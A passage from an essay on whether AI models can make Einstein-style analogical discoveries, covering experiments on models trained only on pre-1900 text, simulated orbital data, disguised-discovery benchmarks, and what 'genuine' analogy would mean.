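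*AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article based on a report in *Nature*, describes the boldest test so far. The independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model on text from before 1900, then gave it the thought experiment about the lift and observations that later led to quantum theory. One of its answers described light as breaking up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but the model mostly failed and imitated the language of old physics books.

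Hla's test was like the version of the fortress experiment with a hint, because he had supplied the source. Failing with a hint looks worse than failing to notice the analogy without one. But a weak model would fail whether or not learning machines can make analogies, so the test needs a check on the other abilities the task requires. As one such check, Talkie's makers trained a second model of the same design on modern web text. Talkie did about as well as the second model on basic language and number tasks but worse on most others, partly because old print is hard to scan. In their trials, a model trained on ordinary scans gained only 30 percent as much from the same amount of computing as one trained on human transcriptions.

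Some researchers generate artificial data instead of using old books. 张 also reports an experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and his colleagues. They gave an orbit-predicting model many simulated solar systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model produced a different, incorrect law for each system. Because the researchers knew exactly which relation the systems shared, the model's failure to find it is a cleaner negative result than Hla's. But they tested only one model, built for orbits, so the experiment doesn't show what a large language model would do.

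In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) predicts such failures. He argues that Einstein had too little data to infer his starting assumptions statistically, and could not deduce them because they were premises. Einstein instead used abduction, which means proposing a new explanation, and Zahavy thinks language models are structurally incapable of it. The experimental results so far fit his prediction, but the models trained on old text are too weak to test a claim about structure. The unit distance proof doesn't refute him either, since it started from accepted mathematics.

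An easier method is to test a modern model on disguised discoveries. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues reword landmark discoveries as puzzles without the technical terms. This stops a model from answering by keyword, but a model that has read thousands of accounts of a discovery may still recognise it, because only a training cutoff before the discovery removes that knowledge.

### What "genuine" could mean

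Some critics will reply that none of these tests can show genuine analogy, because every test is finite and a large enough table of stored answers could pass it. Whenever a machine passes, a critic can suggest a cleverer shortcut it might have used.

No machine can have stored the answers for every ordering of the alphabet, because there are 26 × 25 × 24 × … × 1 of them, about 4 × 10²⁶. If a machine succeeds on alphabets drawn at random, it must have some compact procedure that uses the order given in the problem. A critic can still say that this procedure isn't genuine analogy, but it is then hard to say what the missing ingredient would do.

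*Bongard Problems* (Hodges, 2026) discusses puzzles that Hofstadter admired. Each shows two groups of pictures, and the solver has to find what everything on the left shares and everything on the right lacks. Hofstadter called the solver a pattern-recognizer and put the skill close to the core of intelligence. Hodges therefore thinks the important questions are how abstract a machine's patterns can become and whether it recognises them in situations unlike earlier ones.

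That changes the question from whether a model has an ability to how far the ability transfers. A model might apply a rule to new letters but not to a new alphabet, or to a new alphabet but not to a story with the same structure. It might succeed at all of these when someone points out the source, yet never retrieve the source unprompted. Each of these steps can be tested. Mitchell's objection is that nobody can say what is unfamiliar to a model trained on nearly everything. This is less of a problem for models with a known training cutoff date.

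Transfer tests can't show whether analogy-making is "genuine" in every sense of the word. If it means using the process people use, we also need evidence from errors, stated rules and internal states, because two solvers can transfer equally far by different processes. If it means being aware of the likeness, the question is about consciousness, which analogy tests don't measure. But Pfungst didn't have to define genuine arithmetic to find the conditions under which the horse's answers stopped being right.
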